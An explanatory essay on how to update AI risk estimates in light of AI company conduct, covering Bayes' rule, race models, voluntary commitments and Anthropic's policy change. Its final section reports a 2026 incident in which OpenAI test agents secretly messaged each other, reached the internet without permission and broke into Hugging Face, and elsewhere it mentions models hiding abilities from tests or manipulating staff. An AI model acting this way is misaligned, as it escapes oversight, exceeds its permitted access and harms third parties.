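# Revising estimates of AI risk when AI companies behave worse than expected

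## Risk estimates and how evidence changes them

An existential risk estimate, which researchers informally call "p(doom)", is a person's probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It depends partly on beliefs about the AI companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Other things being equal, someone who expects these companies to be careful will have a lower estimate than someone who does not. If the companies then behave worse than expected, the estimate should presumably rise, but how far is much less obvious.

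In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reported that OpenAI acknowledged a problem, investigated, and announced changes to its testing and monitoring. One employee of an AI safety organisation, who had until then put p(doom) at 5 to 15%, wrote in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* that AI companies were behaving more recklessly than the writer had thought possible. The writer asked what this meant for their earlier view but gave no new estimate.

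### What the estimate means

Some probabilities are frequencies. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year means that about 5 in 100 similar drivers will have one. P(doom) is instead a degree of belief, because there is no population of similar planets to count. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes such a subjective probability as a statement about an assessor's beliefs given the knowledge available to them, and recommends that the assessor also describe that knowledge and its strength.

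People also define the outcome differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Someone who counts only extinction in June but includes loss of control in September will report a higher number even if their view of the risk hasn't changed.

People state these estimates as numbers mainly because words are less precise. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, imagines an expert panel that calls a crewed Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely". That could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might act quite differently on each. He adds that giving a probability doesn't imply expertise. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone knows to be biased without knowing which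 way. A listener who wants to know how much evidence supports a number therefore has to ask. Estimates from people at AI companies may rest on rather little. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10 to 20%, has said that anybody who gives such estimates is making a wild guess.

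### The objection that the numbers have no method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters cannot adequately justify their probabilities to a sceptic. Insurers can use a reference class, a set of sufficiently similar past cases, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers have never observed a large asteroid hitting the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate with physics. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI risk estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on the forecaster's own judgement.

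These judgements also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with training and strong records in forecasting, was 0.38%. Track records cannot be used to decide which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%.

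*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is no standardised way to calculate p(doom). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing work on catastrophic risk usually describes uncertainty with narratives and scenarios rather than explicit probabilities.

Alexander, who defends putting probabilities on AI risk, agrees that people should hold them more lightly than probabilities about elections, but maintains that a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object to basing public policy on these forecasts, because a government must justify costly restrictions to people who disagree, but they allow that forecasts may help private decision makers. A person working out what to believe about AI is more like a private decision maker than a government.

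The objection also weakens a revision less than the original number because company conduct is a more ordinary kind of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the views people started with, since so little evidence bears on the question. But companies act repeatedly, some of what they do becomes public, and they can be compared with companies in other industries. Someone may have decent grounds for thinking that a careless company is twice as likely as a careful one to have a certain kind of accident, without good grounds for starting at 10% instead of 3%.

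Changes in a forecast can be informative in themselves. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The site's forecasters collectively put the probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. But this is a single favourable case, and events settled the question within weeks, which is a kind of check that no estimate of human extinction will ever get.

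### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard rule for revising a degree of belief is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

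*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical test as an example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. A positive result roughly doubles the probability of illness from 20%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

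The rule works the same way for good news. A negative result occurs in 10% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 1/7, so it lowers the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 1:28, or a probability of about 3%. The size of the change also depends on the starting probability. If only 1% of patients were sick, a positive result would raise the probability to about 3%, an increase of 2 percentage points, compared with 23 points when the starting probability is 20%.

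Separating the prior from the likelihood ratio also helps show where people disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out, people with different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data. Researchers can measure this for a medical test, but nobody has measured how often a careful AI company loses control of its agents. The likelihood ratio here is therefore also a judgement, but people can argue about it separately from the prior.

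Writing the numbers down can also expose mistakes that words like "negligible" and "very small" would hide. The Metaculus manager imagines two people who learn that an AI-enabled cyberattack has shut down the American power grid for a day. One had put existential risk at 10% and the chance of such an attack at 80%, and raises the risk estimate only to 10.2%. The other, a sceptic, had put the risk at one in a million and the chance of an attack at 1%, and raises the risk estimate to one in a thousand. The sceptic was more surprised and so should revise more, but the sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk, already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. This violates conservation of expected evidence, the principle that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities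 one expects to hold after seeing the evidence.

### Three things that people call updating

When someone says an incident "updated" their p(doom), they may mean any of three changes. Suppose someone whose estimate was 10% before the summer now has a lower opinion of the AI companies.

One possibility is that the person has learned a fact about an unchanged world, just as the test in the example revealed whether the patient was already sick. In this case, AI companies were always like this, but outsiders could not see it. Bayes' rule applies directly. The old estimate may have been reasonable given what the person knew, but the discovery also changes how to interpret past evidence. If a company's monitoring was already poor in 2024, its years without reported incidents are less reassuring than they looked, because the company may have missed some incidents.

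Another possibility is that the world has changed. The companies may have become worse, perhaps because competition intensified, or they may have kept the same habits while their models became more dangerous. Axios observes that the conditions behind p(doom) estimates changed dramatically within a year, as AI systems became more autonomous, better at hacking and better at speeding up AI research. In this case, the person's old view of the companies could have been correct at the time, and the companies' earlier record is still useful evidence about earlier conditions. The person now has to judge whether the decline will continue, stop or reverse. An estimate of the eventual outcome should already have included the changes the person foresaw, so only the unforeseen part of the decline calls for a revision.

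The remaining possibility is that the person's earlier reasoning was wrong. They may have ignored the companies when making the estimate, or relied on them without examining why. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, documents such a case unusually well. A year earlier, his estimate had been 3.38%. He had multiplied his probabilities for a series of claims about AI to get an "inside view" of 37.5%, then cut it by more than a factor of ten, partly because AI developers and senior officials seemed to think that things would be fine. By August 2026, new evidence had raised the inside view only to 42.22%. If he had kept the old discount, which divided the odds by about 17, his final estimate would have been roughly 4%. Nearly all of the remaining increase to 17.42% came from his decision that the discount had been a mistake. He called his earlier trust in the developers naive,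 since people can see a risk and proceed anyway.

When an incident leads someone to notice that their earlier risk estimate was poorly reasoned, the appropriate procedure is to work out what the estimate should have been before the incident, and then apply the incident's likelihood ratio to that corrected prior. Bayes' rule does not cover the first step, because it assumes that the person had reasoned properly until the evidence arrived. Someone who skips that step and credits the whole change to the incident will overrate how much it proved, while someone who correctly sees that it proved little may leave a bad estimate in place.

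The complaint about method also applies to corrections, because much of the difference between Robins's two published estimates depends on choices that no event in 2026 required. He now gives a weight of 60% to the median superforecaster's much lower estimate, and admits that this weight is largely arbitrary. If he had kept the 80% he gave superforecasters the year before and made all his other changes, his estimate would have been about 9%.

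### Motive and competence

Calling a company "reckless" can mean that it does not care enough to take precautions, or that it wants to take them but lacks the institutional competence to do so. Institutional competence is an organisation's ability to carry out the precautions it intends, including noticing and correcting its own failures.

Organisations can fail to recognise a risk even when everyone involved wants to avoid a disaster. In *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, Assa (2026) separates a risk from an institution's recognition of it, and treats a real but unrecognised risk as a hazard of its own. Drawing on examples such as banking and flood control, he argues that many failures arise because one unit assumes that another knows about a problem, is responsible for it or has reported it to management. Assa also argues that an institution sometimes has to act on a risk before it has enough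 evidence to certify it, so an organisation that always waits for certainty will act too late even when its analysis is good.

A company can also behave badly and still succeed. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. It cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew about and downplayed flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system before two crashes killed 346 people. Both firms remained giants of their industries. Commercial success, or skill at building a product, is therefore weak evidence of good motives or institutional competence. An AI company can train an excellent model and still be bad at keeping track of what the model does.

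The evidence from the summer of 2026 points to more than one defect. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) lists unexpectedly basic IT security errors at OpenAI, which are mostly evidence about competence. Concealing an incident, by contrast, is evidence about a company's motives. The distinction affects what to predict next, because stronger incentives can change a company's motives fairly quickly, whereas a company that wants to be careful and fails needs better procedures, staff and oversight.

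### What a full update requires

A full update moves a belief as far as the evidence warrants and also revises every other belief that depended on it. For example, the person with the 10% estimate might conclude that AI companies are less competent than previously thought. The old opinion may have led them to trust the companies' published safety tests, or to assume that a company would notice a dangerous model before releasing it. If they now consider the companies incompetent but leave these other beliefs unchanged, the update is only partial, however strongly they feel about the companies.

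Taking full account of new evidence may change a belief only slightly. If a careful company would have had the same accident almost as often as a careless one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the belief should barely change. Evidence of bad behavior can also raise the estimated risk in one respect and lower it in another. Robins raised his probability that humans would identify and stop a dangerous AI system from 20% to 30% because recent incidents, though they counted against the companies, had served as warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe that could prompt a stronger response.

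The same standard applies to people who become less worried. *My AI vibes are shifting* lists several changed considerations and lowers p(doom) from 5% to 1%. A commenter replied that it was unclear why those considerations, taken together, should produce that reduction.

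## The assumption that self-interest makes AI companies careful

Many people who expect AI companies to be careful give the same reason: the people who run them would die in a catastrophe too. This is the self-interest assumption, the belief that AI companies will take adequate care because a catastrophe would also harm them. It can hold down a person's risk estimate for years without that person ever writing it out. In steps, the argument is:

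1. A catastrophe would kill the people who develop advanced AI, or at least ruin them.
2. They know this.
3. They can tell when a system is dangerous.
4. They are able to hold it back.
5. They will therefore hold it back.

Self-interest makes developers careful only if they care more about avoiding the danger than about what they would gain by going ahead. People knowingly climb dangerous mountains, so this extra premise needs its own support.

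### Who relied on it

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that AI would be "safe by default", including Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gives a rough 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. His main reason is that he expects AI to improve gradually, so systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in fatal ones, and researchers will fix the underlying fault each time. He expects institutions to make these fixes because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Shah did not want readers to rely heavily on the number, and wrote in the comments under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* that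 on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, made a weaker version of this assumption. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimates that failure to make AI do what its developers intend reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, a figure he says he made up. He thinks people won't want to build an AI that works against them, and that more of them will act on this as evidence of danger gets stronger. This is one of several "saving throws", any of which might prevent a disaster. Others are that the problem turns out not to exist, or to be easy.

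The other interviewees relied less on developers' motives. Robin Hanson, an economist, mainly expected slow, piecemeal progress. Adam Gleave thought researchers would eventually work on safety, but complained that the field had become almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of rigorous engineering. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) points out that some of the optimists' central claims are questions for economists or sociologists more than for AI safety researchers. One example is the claim that researchers will repair a broken system properly instead of patching it and releasing it again. She also notes that both Shah and Christiano named institutions' conduct as evidence that could change their minds, so they were treating the companies' carefulness as a prediction that events could contradict.

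In one forum exchange, a commenter put the argument more bluntly, saying that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have families, that they would die like everyone else, and that no amount of money would save them. The commenter compared them to a king who takes the same vaccine as his subjects. Another commenter replied that a vaccine that killed everyone within a week would never spread, but that a ruler could talk himself into one whose harm came ten years later, especially if it came with a lucrative deal.

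### How much of the harm developers would bear

AI developers have a selfish reason to avoid causing human extinction, since they would die too. Self-interest is a weaker restraint for smaller disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. An accident that killed ten thousand people and one that killed ten million might cost its shareholders the same amount. Many accidents also hurt people outside the company first, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

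Even if AI caused human extinction, developers would lose only their own lives and the people and things they care about, while they would collect an unusually large share of the benefits if all went well. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers should refuse even though the driver shares the risk.

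People differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would tolerate in exchange for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk amounts to an expected 160 million deaths. A founder who hopes for enormous wealth and a place in history might accept more than 2% on purely selfish grounds. Self-interest therefore limits the risk developers will take, but only to the level they themselves find acceptable. Häggström adds that applying a limit to each new model separately would not protect people for long. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

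### Why developers proceed when they know the danger

The leaders of the largest AI companies are aware of the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Both signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Häggström concludes that ignorance cannot explain their behaviour. He suggests that they may think someone else will build the technology anyway, believe humanity is better off if their own company builds it first, share a culture of confidence that "we can handle it", or be responding to ordinary commercial pressure.

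Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods, give a longer explanation in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It. They regard self-destructive behaviour as historically normal. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. People also get used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe and keep working.

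Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that many executives believe their own warnings the way people believe in looking for traffic before crossing a road. They argue that in 2015, talk of the end of the world could attract money and respect, and a person could repeat the argument without ever picturing their own friends dead. Other executives may believe the warnings and carry on anyway. Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

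Much of this is guesswork about other people's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. They chose their inventors because these men came to harm, and they don't say how many careful inventors lived to old age. The examples show that fear for one's own life can fail to keep people safe, but not how often it fails.

The argument about selection is stronger because it doesn't require guessing what anyone privately thinks. People convinced that superintelligence would be lethal did not start companies to build it, so the founders were people who had found some reason to think it would be all right. The same selection happens each time a company decides whether to go ahead. Suppose a system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and five developers estimate the risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Their average is right. But if each developer goes ahead whenever its own estimate is 10% or lower, two of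 them will build the system and expose everyone, including themselves, to a risk that neither would knowingly have accepted.

### Whether they can recognise a dangerous system

Even a developer determined to survive needs to know when to stop. AI companies test each model for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström describes three problems with these tests. They may miss dangers because no finite set of tests can cover every situation in which a model will be used. A sufficiently capable model may also notice that it is being tested and hide its abilities. Finally, the company has to run the model internally to test it, which is itself unsafe if the model is good at manipulating staff.

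Shah expected an easier task, because he thought any AI that led to extinction would have to deceive people, and that researchers would catch earlier, clumsier attempts and investigate them. When the interviewers asked whether researchers might mistake such an attempt for an ordinary malfunction, he said this seemed unlikely but that he had no particular argument against it. Tests and early failures can reveal some dangers, but the self-interest assumption requires developers to recognise the fatal one before it is too late.

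### Competition

Developers who recognise a danger may still put themselves at a disadvantage if they hold back alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

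Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

This set-up meets nearly all the conditions that the self-interest argument depends on. The teams still cut their precautions, even though no outcome is worse than disaster for any of them, they all know how much risk their precautions leave, and any of them could choose complete safety.

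The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

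*s* = μ / (*en*),

or they choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*. A larger number of teams makes each one less likely to win, so a team has less to lose from a dangerous AI of its own, while the gain from edging ahead stays the same.

Information about capabilities makes matters worse. When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', strong teams can take precautions while weak ones gamble. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is *e*, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to go below 0.3, which would give it a less than 0.3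 probability of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 0.6 probability of a rival's success, worth 0.5 to it, which is slightly better.

When μ = 2, capability can differ by up to twice the advantage from dropping all precautions. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
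| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions to both patterns. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own.

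In a newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, having more firms also makes the race riskier, since each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. In some circumstances firms keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The inescapable danger that is supposed to make firms careful therefore gives them a reason to race.

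In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah disputes the premise that the winner takes all. He argues that going a little faster would bring a company only a little more power while raising everyone's risk of extinction, which leaves the company itself worse off. If all the companies see this, caution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no company gains by abandoning it alone. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can produce the same result, since teams in the simplest case choose complete safety when enmity is low enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much companies stand to gain by being first. But companies act on what they expect to gain, so one that expects the first powerful AI to decide the future will race even if Shah is right that it won't. Shah says he would worry more if the prize were larger, or if the risk were real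 and some developers didn't believe in it.

### Staff, firms and competence

Both race models treat a company as a single decision maker, but its employees have their own interests. The forum commenter who defended the companies pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic together had almost 2,000 employees, and asked whether none of them cared about their families. They surely do, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe why an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger might stay. By resigning, the researcher would give up a six- or seven-figure salary and hardly change the risk, because OpenAI would continue, and Google would continue if OpenAI stopped. Two thousand people can each reason this way and together produce a result they all fear. Yudkowsky and Soares think cynics overstate this explanation, but accept that it is partly right. An employee who wants to stop a release may also lack the authority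 to do it.

Even when staff and management agree on precautions, a company may lack the institutional competence to carry them out. Anaesthetists are a good example because bad motives had so little to do with their failure. From the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients died from anaesthesia, and the rate hardly moved for more than two decades despite extensive research. In the 1980s the profession adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut the rate by a factor of about a hundred. One explanation Yudkowsky and Soares quote is that anaesthetists had grown used to a death rate that looked good by the standards of other medicine, and treated each death as a tragedy nobody could have prevented.

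Gleave's complaint about flashy results was of this kind. He trusted aeronautical engineers more than AI researchers because their field emphasizes reliability more, though he noted that even their early systems have accidents. Christiano argued that incompetence weakens several safeguards at once, because people too incompetent to make AI safe are also more likely to fail to coordinate on not building it.

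### Greenspan's mistake

The closest historical parallel comes from banking. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, opposed tighter regulation of financial derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on that of other assets. He trusted banks to control their own risks because their owners stood to lose the most if they didn't. On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

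Greenspan said in his prepared statement that he and others who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders were "in a state of shocked disbelief". He blamed investors' appetite for securities backed by risky mortgages, and risk models that generally used data from only the previous two decades, a period of euphoria. If the models had included periods of stress, he said, banks would have held much more capital. When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, questioned him, Greenspan said he had been wrong to presume that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders. He said he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, though he did not know how significant or permanent it was. Waxman suggested that his view of the world had not been right. Greenspan agreed, and said he was shocked precisely because he had seen considerable evidence for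 forty years or more that it was working exceptionally well.

Banks had a strong motive to avoid ruin and knew it was possible, but they failed to recognise the danger, partly because they had studied only calm years. Greenspan made a related error when he took decades without a collapse as evidence that self-interest would prevent one. Someone who cites the absence of an AI catastrophe so far as evidence that self-interest makes AI companies careful is making much the same error.

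AI developers have a stronger personal reason to be careful than bankers did. A bank executive could wreck the firm and keep the bonuses from earlier years, and a large bank could hope for a government rescue, but neither is possible after human extinction. But bankers still misjudged the risk, even though they had centuries of financial crises to learn from, could measure their losses in dollars and had government supervisors. AI developers have never seen a loss of control on a catastrophic scale. The parallel therefore gives more reason to doubt that developers will recognise the danger than to doubt that they want to avoid it. It is also a single case, and one that people remember because self-interest failed.

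### What self-interest still buys

A defender can accept most of these objections and reply that some care is better than none. In the race between five hostile teams who know nothing about each other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, whereas teams that did not mind a disaster would choose 0. The Manhattan Project is a real example of this. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, people were still not certain that the explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and the project assigned three physicists to investigate. Their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The physicists presumably investigated partly because they would have died with everyone else, but the test went ahead even though the question was not fully settled.

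The stronger argument in the reply is that self-interest should make companies more careful as the danger becomes easier to see. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal 2019) reports Christiano's view that people who aren't worried now may well become worried as AI approaches human-level intelligence. Gleave mentioned that self-driving cars have very obvious risks and had a reasonably good safety record. A visible danger may also help companies stop racing each other. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that credibly commits to slower and safer development leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can benefit.

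This reply depends on warnings arriving early and everyone understanding them in the same way. Shah said that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70% instead of 10%, although he had little confidence in that figure. The forum commenter's opponent argued that high stakes usually increase the pressure on people to rationalise what they are doing. Managers therefore have a strong reason to explain away a warning if acting on it would make their company lose its lead.

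So it is reasonable to expect some care from AI companies, and more of it when the danger is obvious and competition is weak. The argument does not justify taking *adequate* care for granted. A person whose 10% estimate did so has to consider how much higher the risk would be with less careful companies, and whether actual companies behave as the assumption predicts. Public calls for regulation are a poor test, because a company that is careful and a company that feels trapped in a race could both make them. If self-interest does make companies adequately careful, outsiders should see them do the following:

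- delay or withhold a system when their own tests point to serious danger, even with a rival close behind;
- find and fix the cause of an alarming incident before using the system again, instead of patching the symptom;
- keep their safety commitments after these become expensive;
- strengthen their precautions at least as fast as their models become more capable;
- invite outsiders to look for faults, since a fault that the company missed could kill its own staff.

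## What AI companies have done since 2023

Since 2023, AI companies have sometimes behaved as the self-interest assumption predicts and sometimes not. Outsiders know about many of these cases, good and bad, only because the companies chose to disclose them.

### Commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models could and could not do, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, for a total of sixteen, which did not include xAI.

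The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. One indicator, for example, is whether the company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it was doing what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so that each company controlled its own score through what it published. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of these and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

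The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, of which Apple scored lowest (13.3%).

The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company changed its behaviour because of its promise.

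Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got all three points. The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but the higher figure cannot be right, because the other five companies had at most two points each, which limits the average to 20.8%. Companies also scored poorly on encouraging outsiders to report faults, averaging 34.4%, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks named in the commitments, and only these two had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies met most of this commitment without doing anything, because they didn't make models that produce either.

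A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of what they did, and they may have good reasons for keeping their security arrangements secret. A point could also be fairly easy to earn, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

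### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was much more specific than the vague White House commitments. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

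Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, saying that it reinforced what had worked, improved what had not, and made the company's decisions more transparent. The new version dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and the new rules as more flexible. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the new rules mean Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

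Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company should not bind itself in advance. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

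*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, defends the change on different grounds. The policy had always allowed revisions, and had warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. Anthropic thus made the change openly and under a condition it had stated in advance, though that was also the condition under which the pledge would have been hard to keep. Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times, most recently on 26 May 2026.

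### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the alert of 27 June, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is the source for OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July.

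| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, although OpenAI has not given it a way to communicate with them. |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using this unapproved channel, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff on call trace it to the agents' messages and decide not to stop the test. |
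| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI's security team opens an incident, rebuilds the affected service and lets testing resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
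| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to investigate and to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |

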